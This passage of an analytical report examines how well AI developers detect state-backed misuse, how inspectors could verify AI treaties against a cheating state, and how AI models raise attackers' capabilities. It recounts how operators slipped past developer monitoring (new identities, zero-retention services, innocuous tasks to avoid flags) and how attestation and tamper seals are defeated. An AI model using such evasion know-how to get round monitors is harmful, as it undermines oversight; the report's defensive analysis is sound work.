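In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Some of the virologists had links to military institutions. One request concerned genetic changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it spread more easily, research that could serve either medicine or weapons. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days and later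 used subscriptions under new identities. A developer that reports only how quickly it bans accounts would count this case as a success, even though the operator regained access.

### Why a list of detected cases gives no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of operations a developer detects divided by the number that take place. A threat report covers some of the operations the developer detected but does not give the total that took place. If a developer has caught 50 operations, there may have been 55 in total or 5,000.

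The cases that developers catch also differ from those they miss. Suppose 100 careless operators and 100 careful ones misuse a model, and the developer catches 90 of the careless and five of the careful. Someone reading the list of caught operators might conclude that about 95% of attackers are careless, when only half are. The developer would also know almost nothing about the careful operators, whom it most needs to stop.

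Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. In a separate study of cyberattackers, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset it knew enough about to assess their techniques. It found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the study can't show what both missed. An attacker who leaves few traces is less likely to be included in such a dataset, even after being caught.

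A systematic search by Anthropic gives somewhat better evidence. It covered 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. But it covered only users whom Anthropic could already connect to those institutions.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases two independent detection methods both missed by comparing the cases each found. If automated monitoring finds 40 operations, outside tips find 30 and 20 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The two lists contain 50 different operations, so both methods missed about ten. Developers could let others attempt this estimate by publishing how each case came to light. The estimate would still undercount state-backed operations, because an operator skilled enough to evade the monitor is probably also less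 likely to prompt a tip.

### The contractors Anthropic learned about from outside

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a case of unauthorised access that its monitoring hadn't uncovered. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

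The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic found out in April through an outside tip and contained the incident within 90 minutes, but detection took weeks and might have taken much longer without the tip. Nobody took model weights or customer data, and Anthropic judged the risk to be low after reviewing the logs. thezvi agrees that biological weapons work was unlikely and considers distillation the bigger worry.

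Press reports from the same month may describe the same incident or a similar one. Fortune (2026) reported that a group had gained access to Mythos Preview partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group had guessed the model's online location from leaked information about the company's past practices. Tom's Hardware added that the group gave the model only simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid attention. A monitor that looks for cyberattacks would not flag these tasks, so to catch a group like this, the developer has to notice who is using the model.

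The risk report also disclosed a larger gap on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the biology filters and the logging that feeds reviews. About 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges in that time, and monitoring of other traffic, however good, can't support a claim about those exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude search the raw transcripts, and staff who read the most worrying ones found no clearly concerning misuse. The company said that finding the gap made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about.

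### Testing a detection claim against a state

A developer could hire an independent team to run mock campaigns without warning the staff who handle alerts. To imitate a state attacker, the team would need thousands of accounts, separate payment methods and intermediaries, months of time and knowledge of how the monitor works. Some campaigns should go through contractors, cloud platforms and zero-retention services. The developer would measure detection time from the first request and report every campaign it missed and the number of false alarms.

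If the developer caught all of 30 independent mock campaigns within two weeks, it could say with 95% confidence that it would miss fewer than 10% of similar ones. This would be far better evidence than a list of bans. But the result would cover only the methods the testers used, so the developer would need government testers who have run such operations before it could say much about how well it would catch a state.

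The mock campaigns should also be as small as a useful operation could be. Anthropic found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, so catching a campaign of 23 million exchanges doesn't show that a developer would catch the smallest one worth running. A state's weapons scientists might need only a handful of answers, which would leave no unusual volume to detect. Anthropic has concluded that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users.

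## Verifying AI agreements when the inspected state controls the hardware

A developer monitors accounts on servers it controls, but if two rival states agreed to limit AI training, each would have to check data centres that the other controls. The inspected state would own the buildings and chips and employ the guards. It might also have designed and made the chips, and it could spend years looking for ways to cheat. The government being inspected would therefore be the adversary, whereas at a nuclear plant the government writes the design basis threat that the operator prepares for.

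*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how inspectors could check whether a state is following rules on AI if it is determined to hide violations. In the paper's scenario, the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user may all be helping the government. Many of the computer security experts interviewed for the paper said this differed from the threats they usually consider.

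The inspected state also has reason to fear the inspectors, who could use their access to steal model weights or sabotage chips. Any monitoring equipment therefore has to satisfy two parties who suspect each other.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four checks: that the state did the AI work it declared, that this work follows the rules, that the state's known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will do so where the check is weakest. If the inspector has a 95% chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, the state will build a hidden one, and the chance of catching the state will be about 30%.

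### How attestation works

An attestation is a signed report from a chip about which software or workload it is running. It could in principle let an inspector check a training run remotely, without seeing the model. The process relies on "fingerprints", short codes computed from a file that change whenever the file changes.

| Step | What happens | What the inspector must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manufacture | The maker puts a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key | The maker kept no copy of the secret key, and the chip matches its published design |
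| 2. Start-up | The chip checks its firmware (its most basic software) and takes a fingerprint of it | The code that does the checking is honest, and the maker hasn't approved malicious firmware |
| 3. Loading the work | The firmware takes fingerprints of the program and, if required, the model and data | The firmware misses nothing, and the files are what the state says they are |
| 4. Challenge | The inspector sends a new random number, so that the state can't reuse an old report | The number reaches the chip that is doing the work |
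| 5. Signing | The chip signs the fingerprints and the random number with its secret key | Nobody else has the key, and nobody can forge the signature |
| 6. Checking | The inspector checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the fingerprints against an approved list | The certificate is genuine, and the approved software really does obey the treaty |
| 7. Counting | The inspector checks that the reports account for every chip's working time | The inspector knows about every chip |

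A valid signature shows only that someone with the secret key signed the report, so the key is the most important part. In *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for secure memory modules, the manufacturer embeds a private key that never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer or a third party vouches for it. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind such keys from one generation of AMD server chips. The signature method could also fail, and that risk has been less remote since AI developers announced new weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026.

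A state that works with the chip's maker can cheat before the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden changes by stripping a random sample of chips layer by layer and comparing them with the declared design. This is slow and expensive because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and it doesn't show that the declared design is free of backdoors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single method of checking design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

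A state could also mislead inspectors with genuine reports, by disguising a model's weights as ordinary data or deleting the report of a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues propose that chips keep a secure count of their reports, so that an inspector would notice a missing one, but they have no complete method for recognising disguised models.

Attestation is part of confidential computing, the in-chip data protection that RAND includes among its SL4 measures. Under a treaty, it could let an inspector test a state's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has already used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic.

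### The physical attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on confidential computing in Intel and AMD servers. All three need physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | The server's motherboard | Secrecy and integrity of protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
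| WireTap | Under $1,000 | A server using SGX, one of Intel's protection systems | SGX attestation, so an unprotected machine can pass as a protected one |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | A newer server and control of its operating system | Intel attestation; secrecy of protected data on AMD servers |

The Battering RAM figures come from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues at the University of Birmingham. The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and that second-hand parts brought it below $1,000. An assessment that treated $170,000 as a barrier to hobbyists would have overestimated the cost by a factor of at least 170.

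TEE.fail matters most for AI treaties. Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date, and could then sign any report they liked. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, which let them run AI software with no protection while passing Nvidia's check. An inspector who relied on that check would have accepted a false report.

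Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said it planned no fix for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It had also declined to fix Battering RAM because the attack fell outside its published threat model, as stated in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025).

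Chipmakers sometimes fix flaws that they consider outside their threat model. For example, AMD announced fixes for another such flaw, which requires physical access, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But a treaty inspector couldn't count on chipmakers to do this.

### Why the exclusion suits a cloud customer but not an inspector

A company that rents cloud servers worries mostly about hackers, other customers and administrators who might look at its data. Confidential computing defends against these attackers. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* announced fixes for a flaw that someone with administrator rights could exploit. The provider's locks and guards protect against intruders who want to open the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better.

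The exclusion also has a practical benefit. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel moved to the weaker memory encryption so that it could protect one terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. A large AI model would not fit in 512 megabytes, so a customer who trusts the provider may reasonably prefer the weaker version. But KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could still get the access needed for Battering RAM, and that the attack leaves no trace.

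A treaty inspector's adversary is the inspected state, which also employs the data centre's guards. Better locks would only make it easier for the state to open its own servers unobserved. Some services have responded to TEE.fail by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, but under a treaty this check would only confirm that the machine is where the state can reach it.

A large number of machines would not be much of an obstacle either. Suppose the inspector keeps a register of 10,000 servers, each with its own key, so the state must extract every key it wants to misuse. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack". Even at an hour per server, five people working full time could extract all 10,000 keys in about a year.

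New hardware could remove this weakness but would take time and money. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also say that hardware security in general has a poor record. In 2020, for instance, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. An inspector would therefore want evidence that doesn't depend on the state's own chips.

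### Evidence from several channels

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

1. security features in the chips
2. network taps
3. power meters and other sensors
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. the work of national intelligence agencies

Each layer could in principle detect every kind of violation, so if one failed, others might still catch the state. The scheme covers only violations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

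The table compares five technical and human approaches from this scheme and related proposals.

| Approach | What it assumes the state can't do | What researchers consider unready |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Extract the keys or get the maker to add a backdoor | Secure chip designs; recognising disguised models and data |
| Tamper-resistant enclosures | Open or bypass the enclosure without setting it off | The enclosure and the secure processor inside it |
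| Network taps | Move data around the taps, for instance on a hidden cable or a portable drive | Analysing the traffic; rerunning declared work exactly |
| Power measurement | Bring in unmetered power or hide extra work within the margin of error | Working out how much power each kind of work should use |
| Whistleblowers | Confine the violation to a few loyal people | Little new technology needed, but effectiveness is unclear |

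Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. In the near term, an agreement would have to rely mainly on people.

The six layers are also not fully independent. Chips, taps and sensors all depend on the inspector knowing where the data centre is and what enters and leaves it, so a state that builds a secret site avoids all three. The human layers (whistleblowing, interviews and foreign spying) could still expose the site, but strict secrecy and surveillance of staff would weaken all three. As with RAND's eight layers of defence, a shared weakness can matter more than the number of layers.

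### Locking the chips in enclosures

One response to physical attacks is to put the chip in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes one that holds an AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor", which would control and sign the information that leaves the enclosure. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

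If the processor and its memory were both inside the enclosure, an attacker would have to get through it before trying anything like TEE.fail. But the state might have helped make the enclosure, or might practise on spare copies until it found a way in. An enclosure that can disable chips also gives power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve before any chip is disabled.

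A cheaper enclosure could show signs of tampering without preventing it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this useful where inspectors can visit and don't have to stop misuse immediately. It adds that security designs from other fields would have to cope with the heat of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that tamper-evident measures, including seals and video surveillance, would take one to five years. It describes secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures as key difficulties for the more ambitious design.

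### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps fingerprint all the data and send only the fingerprints to the inspector, while the state stores the data. Later the inspector picks a fingerprint at random, and the state must send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks the result.

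Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. An optical splitter gives the state a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the state can check that only fingerprints leave. The taps also rewrite parts of the traffic in which the state could hide a message, using random numbers that both sides help to generate so that neither can choose them.

Random checks work well when a large share of the records is false. With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching a state that falsifies one record in 1,000.

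A patient state could falsify far fewer records. One part in 100,000 of a full 100-gigabit connection is one megabit per second, enough to move a terabyte of model weights in about three months. If all records are the same size, a single round of 3,200 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding a false one. Repeating the round every day for those three months would raise the chance to about 95%. The inspector therefore needs to keep checking, and the secure facility has to recognise a false record every time.

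The taps stop the results of a forbidden training run from being exported undetected over the tapped cables, but they don't stop the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues leave hidden data centres, physical monitoring of the site and exact reruns to others. The omission of exact reruns is a significant gap because AI systems can give slightly different results each time. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

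Taps between the chips would reveal more about the work. But Baker and colleagues point out that such taps would require changes to proprietary hardware, and that recording everything could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Inspectors would have to store only samples, and nobody has yet found a way to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

### Measuring how hard the chips are working

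Power meters are much simpler than network taps. The inspector uses the readings to estimate how much work the chips could have done, subtracts the declared work and asks the state to explain the rest. The comparison is difficult because a chip's useful output can range from below 1% to about 90% of its theoretical maximum, depending on the task and the software.

Suppose a state runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The inspector assumes that the chips work at 50% of their maximum, and at that rate the declared work accounts for all their time. If the state's engineers secretly reach 60%, the declared work takes only 6 million chip-hours. That leaves 1.2 million for undeclared work, as much as about 1,700 chips would provide in the whole month. With 100,000 chips, the same error would hide the work of about 17,000.

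To be safe, the inspector could assume 60%. But an honest state that reached only 50% could not then account for a sixth of its chips' time. Baker and colleagues suggest also examining the detailed pattern of power use and helping honest operators become more efficient. They concede that large margins of error may remain. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

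### Relying on people to report a violation

Large AI projects have usually needed many people, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the inspector would have a 94% chance of hearing about it. If the state could do the work with 20 people, the chance would fall to 18%.

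A state would try to choose loyal people and keep them under surveillance, so even these figures may be too high. Fewer people may also be involved as AI automates more of the work, but Baker and colleagues think some managers, builders and maintenance workers would still have to know about a large violation.

One proposal is for the state to regularly send relevant employees to meet inspectors in a building the inspectors control. If everyone stays for the same length of time, a visit doesn't identify a whistleblower. Inspectors could offer whistleblowers rewards or asylum. The questions would have to stay within agreed limits so that the programme doesn't become a way to steal trade secrets.

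National intelligence agencies don't need the inspected state's permission to gather evidence. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies rather than finding them itself. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, which makes its evidence harder for other countries to check.

### Data centres that the state hasn't declared

Equipment in a declared data centre can't monitor a building the inspector doesn't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that the proposals concentrated on preventing violations in monitored facilities. They argue that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impractical.

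Public information about where AI chips are and who owns them has large gaps. The research group Epoch AI located the facilities holding 15% of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. The remaining 4.5 million included about 1.1 million that it attributed to China without identifying the owner.

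Satellites can reliably find data centres above about ten megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A state could also divide the work between several buildings. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could evade verification by building underwater. Baker and colleagues note that the state might have to hire one of the few companies experienced in underwater construction, whose staff could report the project.

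New chips should be easier to track than old ones are to find, because very few companies can make advanced chips and the memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, or halt production if necessary. Neither measure would address chips the state had hidden before it signed the agreement.

### What nuclear seals and shared equipment can teach

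Nuclear inspectors have long used tamper-indicating seals, which are meant to show that someone has opened a container, not to prevent it. Starting in the 1990s, a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seal, including some used for nuclear safeguards. One practised person with readily available tools could defeat most of them within minutes without leaving signs that an inspector would notice in an ordinary inspection. The team also found that better training and small design changes often helped. These results are discouraging for verifying AI agreements because a state would have far more time and money than the testers.

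Suppose a data centre has 1,000 sealed enclosures and the state secretly opens 50. An inspector examines 60 at random.

| Chance that an opened seal shows tampering | Chance that the inspector discovers the violation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 5% | 14% |

More inspections help, but they can't fully make up for a poor seal. The figures in the first column would have to come from testers with a state's skills, spare seals to practise on and knowledge of how the inspectors work.

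Building equipment that both sides can trust is another old problem in nuclear verification. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. The inspector worries that the host's equipment will give false readings, and the host worries that the inspector's equipment will record secrets. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into use.

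Random selection is one way to build trust. Suppose the host supplies 100 monitoring devices and has rigged five. If the inspector takes apart 20 chosen at random, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them is rigged. The host can examine a sample in the same way to look for hidden transmitters. This works only if each side can recognise a rigged device, which is much harder with a complex processor than with a simple sensor.

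Baker and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which a small "trusted cluster" of computers checks the state's declarations. The inspector supplies and guards the computers, while the state controls the space around them and everything that leaves it, and may search people on their way out and block radio signals. This lets each side protect its main concern, which is the integrity of the test for the inspector and secrecy for the state. The arrangement seems more promising than asking both sides to trust one chip, although nobody has tested it in a real AI agreement.

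### Catching large violations in time

One reply to these problems is that verification doesn't have to catch everything. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles in 1987, the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification roughly as detecting any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. By this standard, an AI treaty could tolerate small violations and some uncertainty.

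The reply is convincing for large, declared data centres. A state that wants to use thousands of chips for months has to falsify what the taps record, explain the power use and keep its staff quiet. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of catching it, together they have an 88% chance. If the inspectors are still unsure, they can ask questions, demand closer access or request a temporary pause. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that complete shutdown is a reliable last resort, because inspectors can check that the chips are off.

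Detecting a violation in time is harder for AI than these figures suggest. Suppose a forbidden training run takes three months and the inspector has an independent 30% chance of noticing it each month. The chance of noticing it before it ends is about 66%. After that, the state has a finished model that it can copy to a few drives and hide. Closing the data centre would stop further training but would not remove the model. This matters less if the state still needs many chips to use the model.

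Whether a 66% chance of detection would deter a state depends on what it expects to gain and on how the other side would respond. A state might not risk sanctions for a modest commercial advantage, but it might for a model it expected to provide a lasting military lead.

A significant violation is also likely to need fewer chips over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, work that now needs 10,000 H100 chips would need only 1,250 in two years. A data centre with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, so one with 1,250 would be much too small. An agreement could lower its limit, but inspectors would then have to monitor many more buildings.

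Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They think it could be used to monitor the most advanced models and give countries time to prepare defences. If countries need more time, they could also limit chip production, at considerable cost.

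## How AI changes what each class of attacker can do

A treaty or a security level may have to work for years, but its designers usually describe the attacker once, at the start. RAND's attacker classes, for example, set limits on people, time and money. As AI improves, attackers can do more within the same limits.

RAND's experts estimated what each class could do in 2024. The best AI models at about that time could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2026, AISI's testers gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview access to vulnerable networks and told it to attack them. The model carried out multi-stage attacks that would take human professionals days.

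### A lone hacktivist with the output of a team

Anthropic concluded in its September 2026 threat report that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its cases is a French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude in spring 2026 against European political parties, news media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on other people's API keys, which a custom program found in public files.

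With Claude's help, the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress to create administrator accounts on at least four sites without a valid password. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors.

A hacktivist working alone for a month with almost no budget belongs in RAND's OC2, the class of individual professional hackers. Anthropic thinks such a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, which is closer to OC3. Because RAND defines its classes by resources, the hacktivist should stay in OC2, and the estimate of what OC2 attackers can do should rise. SL2 security should stop most opportunistic attacks by OC2, so a developer's claim to have it becomes harder to meet even if its defences haven't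 changed.

AI has probably made some of RAND's 2024 scores out of date. Its experts gave OC2 attackers only 2 out of 5 for finding and using a zero-day. Anthropic's report describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, who used Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

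Anthropic's cases show that AI can replace labour and some expertise, but Anthropic overstates this when it adds that AI gives other attackers capabilities that only states used to have. AI does not give a hacktivist the legal power to intercept communications, or a spy who took a job at the target company three years ago. Political parties are also much easier targets than a frontier AI developer. A Russian-speaking criminal in the same report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

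### Why counting techniques misses the most dangerous attackers

Defenders often judge attackers by their skill or by how many techniques they use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) checked how well this works on the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of banned cyberattackers. It scored each attacker's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage.

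In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it suspects was state-sponsored. The campaign got the maximum risk score of 100, and the attackers had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. But they used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many, and several low-risk attackers used more.

The campaign differed from others in how its operators combined the techniques. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary open-source hacking tools and let it work through the stages of an attack, choosing each next step itself. Across all the accounts, technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28²).

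An adversary model that describes only the attacker's own skill omits an important advantage, the software the attacker can put around an AI model. This advantage spread quickly. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen attackers in every class it investigated working this way, and anyone could download public software that did much of the same work.

The risk scores are higher for attacks in which the model does more, so a campaign that a model largely ran would score highly almost by design. The share of attackers with at least a medium score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the study, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that the most capable attackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic is watching. A post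 on the blog mbgsec (2025) criticised Anthropic's original account of the espionage campaign for including no technical data that others could use to investigate it.

### How big a jump Claude Mythos Preview was

AI developers have a commercial interest in making their models sound powerful, so outside assessments are useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, and measures exploitation by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. On this measure, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

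The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, so the increase may come from more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

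IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues instead that the discovery of unknown flaws is the model's most significant advance. The curl result supports Epoch AI's more cautious view, but it is weak evidence about the many programs that nobody has searched as thoroughly.

The think tank CEPA argues that the leading signals intelligence agencies have probably had abilities similar to those of Mythos for years, and that the model mainly lowers their cost. If so, Mythos weakens safety claims about amateurs and criminals much more than claims about top-tier states. That seems plausible for hacking, where a state could already hire thousands of people, but less convincing for mathematics, where more staff may not produce the key idea.

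### What a cryptographic claim says about the attacker

Cryptographers describe the attacker more precisely than AI developers, chip certifiers or nuclear regulators do. A typical claim is that no attacker who uses at most t steps of computation succeeds with probability above ε. The attacker's identity and motives don't matter, and money, staff and patience matter only insofar as they affect how many steps the attacker can run.

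A 128-bit cipher key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who tries t different keys has a t/2¹²⁸ chance of finding the right one. At a billion billion keys a second, an attacker would try about 3.2 × 10²⁵ keys in a year and have about a 1 in 11 trillion chance of success.

A system has "128-bit security" if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Its key may be longer than 128 bits. Common elliptic-curve systems, which websites use to agree on secret keys and sign messages, have 256-bit keys but only about 128-bit security, because an ordinary computer running the best published attack needs roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys. A large enough quantum computer would need far fewer.

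A claim about what "no attacker" can do covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Nobody has proved such a claim for the cryptographic systems in everyday use. Cryptographers rely instead on decades of failed attempts to find a faster attack. The table shows what a faster attack would mean for an attacker who can perform a billion billion steps a second.

| Steps in the best known attack | Time needed |
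|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 14 days |
| 2⁶⁴ | 18 seconds |

Cryptographers would call a 128-bit system broken in any of the last three rows, because it no longer gives the security they claimed. But this attacker still couldn't read anyone's messages in the 2¹⁰⁰ row.

AI models have already found faster cryptographic attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two by Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the model did that research in about 60 hours. The other was on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. A press report on Human Progress put it at 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier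 attacks. Even a thousandfold speedup removes only about ten bits of security, and neither attack affected a system in use.

An attack can also be a major theoretical advance without making anything easier to break today. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind the newer "post-quantum" systems, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than expected as the systems get larger. But at the sizes people use, it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible.

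### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Other discoveries do affect cryptography in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography on which internet security depends.

These weaknesses are mathematical, so fixing a bug won't remove them. The companies' remedy is to move to post-quantum systems, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but both have brought forward their own switch to post-quantum systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

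Governments had already responded. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on the same day the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and also saw no immediate threat, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. A day later, NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up the switch, starting with high-risk systems. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) records the support of eight technology companies.

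The companies and agencies have not named the algorithms or disclosed how many steps the attacks take. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, says his company received a briefing and advises people to assume that the weaknesses affect RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main systems on today's web. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

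If Valsorda is right, the attack could still belong in either the 40,000-year row or the 14-day row of the table. Withholding the details may keep criminals from using them before the switch is complete, but it also leaves a company that relies on elliptic curves unable to tell whether its 128-bit claim is slightly wrong or useless. Until it knows, it should treat the claim as unsupported.

Outsiders may not be able to settle the matter soon. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including a "first look" at findings. Some attacks are hard to check even with the details. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for a complete attack and see whether it recovers a key. If an attack only offers a speed-up, experts may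 have to study a proof and check that it proves the right thing.

### Which part of the claim a discovery overturns

A mathematical discovery gives attackers no extra computers, money or time, so it changes their chance of success within the limit of t steps but not the limit itself. Suppose a claim about a 128-bit cipher covers attackers with up to 2⁸⁰ steps. By trying keys, they have about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of success. If someone then finds an attack that takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the same attackers are almost certain to succeed, so the claim about them is false.

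The claim was also false when it was made, because the weaknesses, in the words of the joint statement, "have always existed". By contrast, the claim that a $10,000 attacker needed more than a year to break DES was true in 1995 and gradually became false as chips got cheaper. Cryptographers can predict falling chip prices and make keys long enough to allow for them, but they have no comparable way to predict when someone will find a better algorithm.

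Such a discovery can also expose old secrets. According to the NSA release that Tsai quotes, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A state that recorded a developer's encrypted model weights as they moved between data centres could decrypt them if it later became able to break the method that protected the key. Switching to a new algorithm protects only what the developer sends afterwards.

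Some unpublished attacks may be better than any published one. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. RAND credits OC5 attackers with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, so a claim based on published attacks is weakest against them.

### Defenders use AI too

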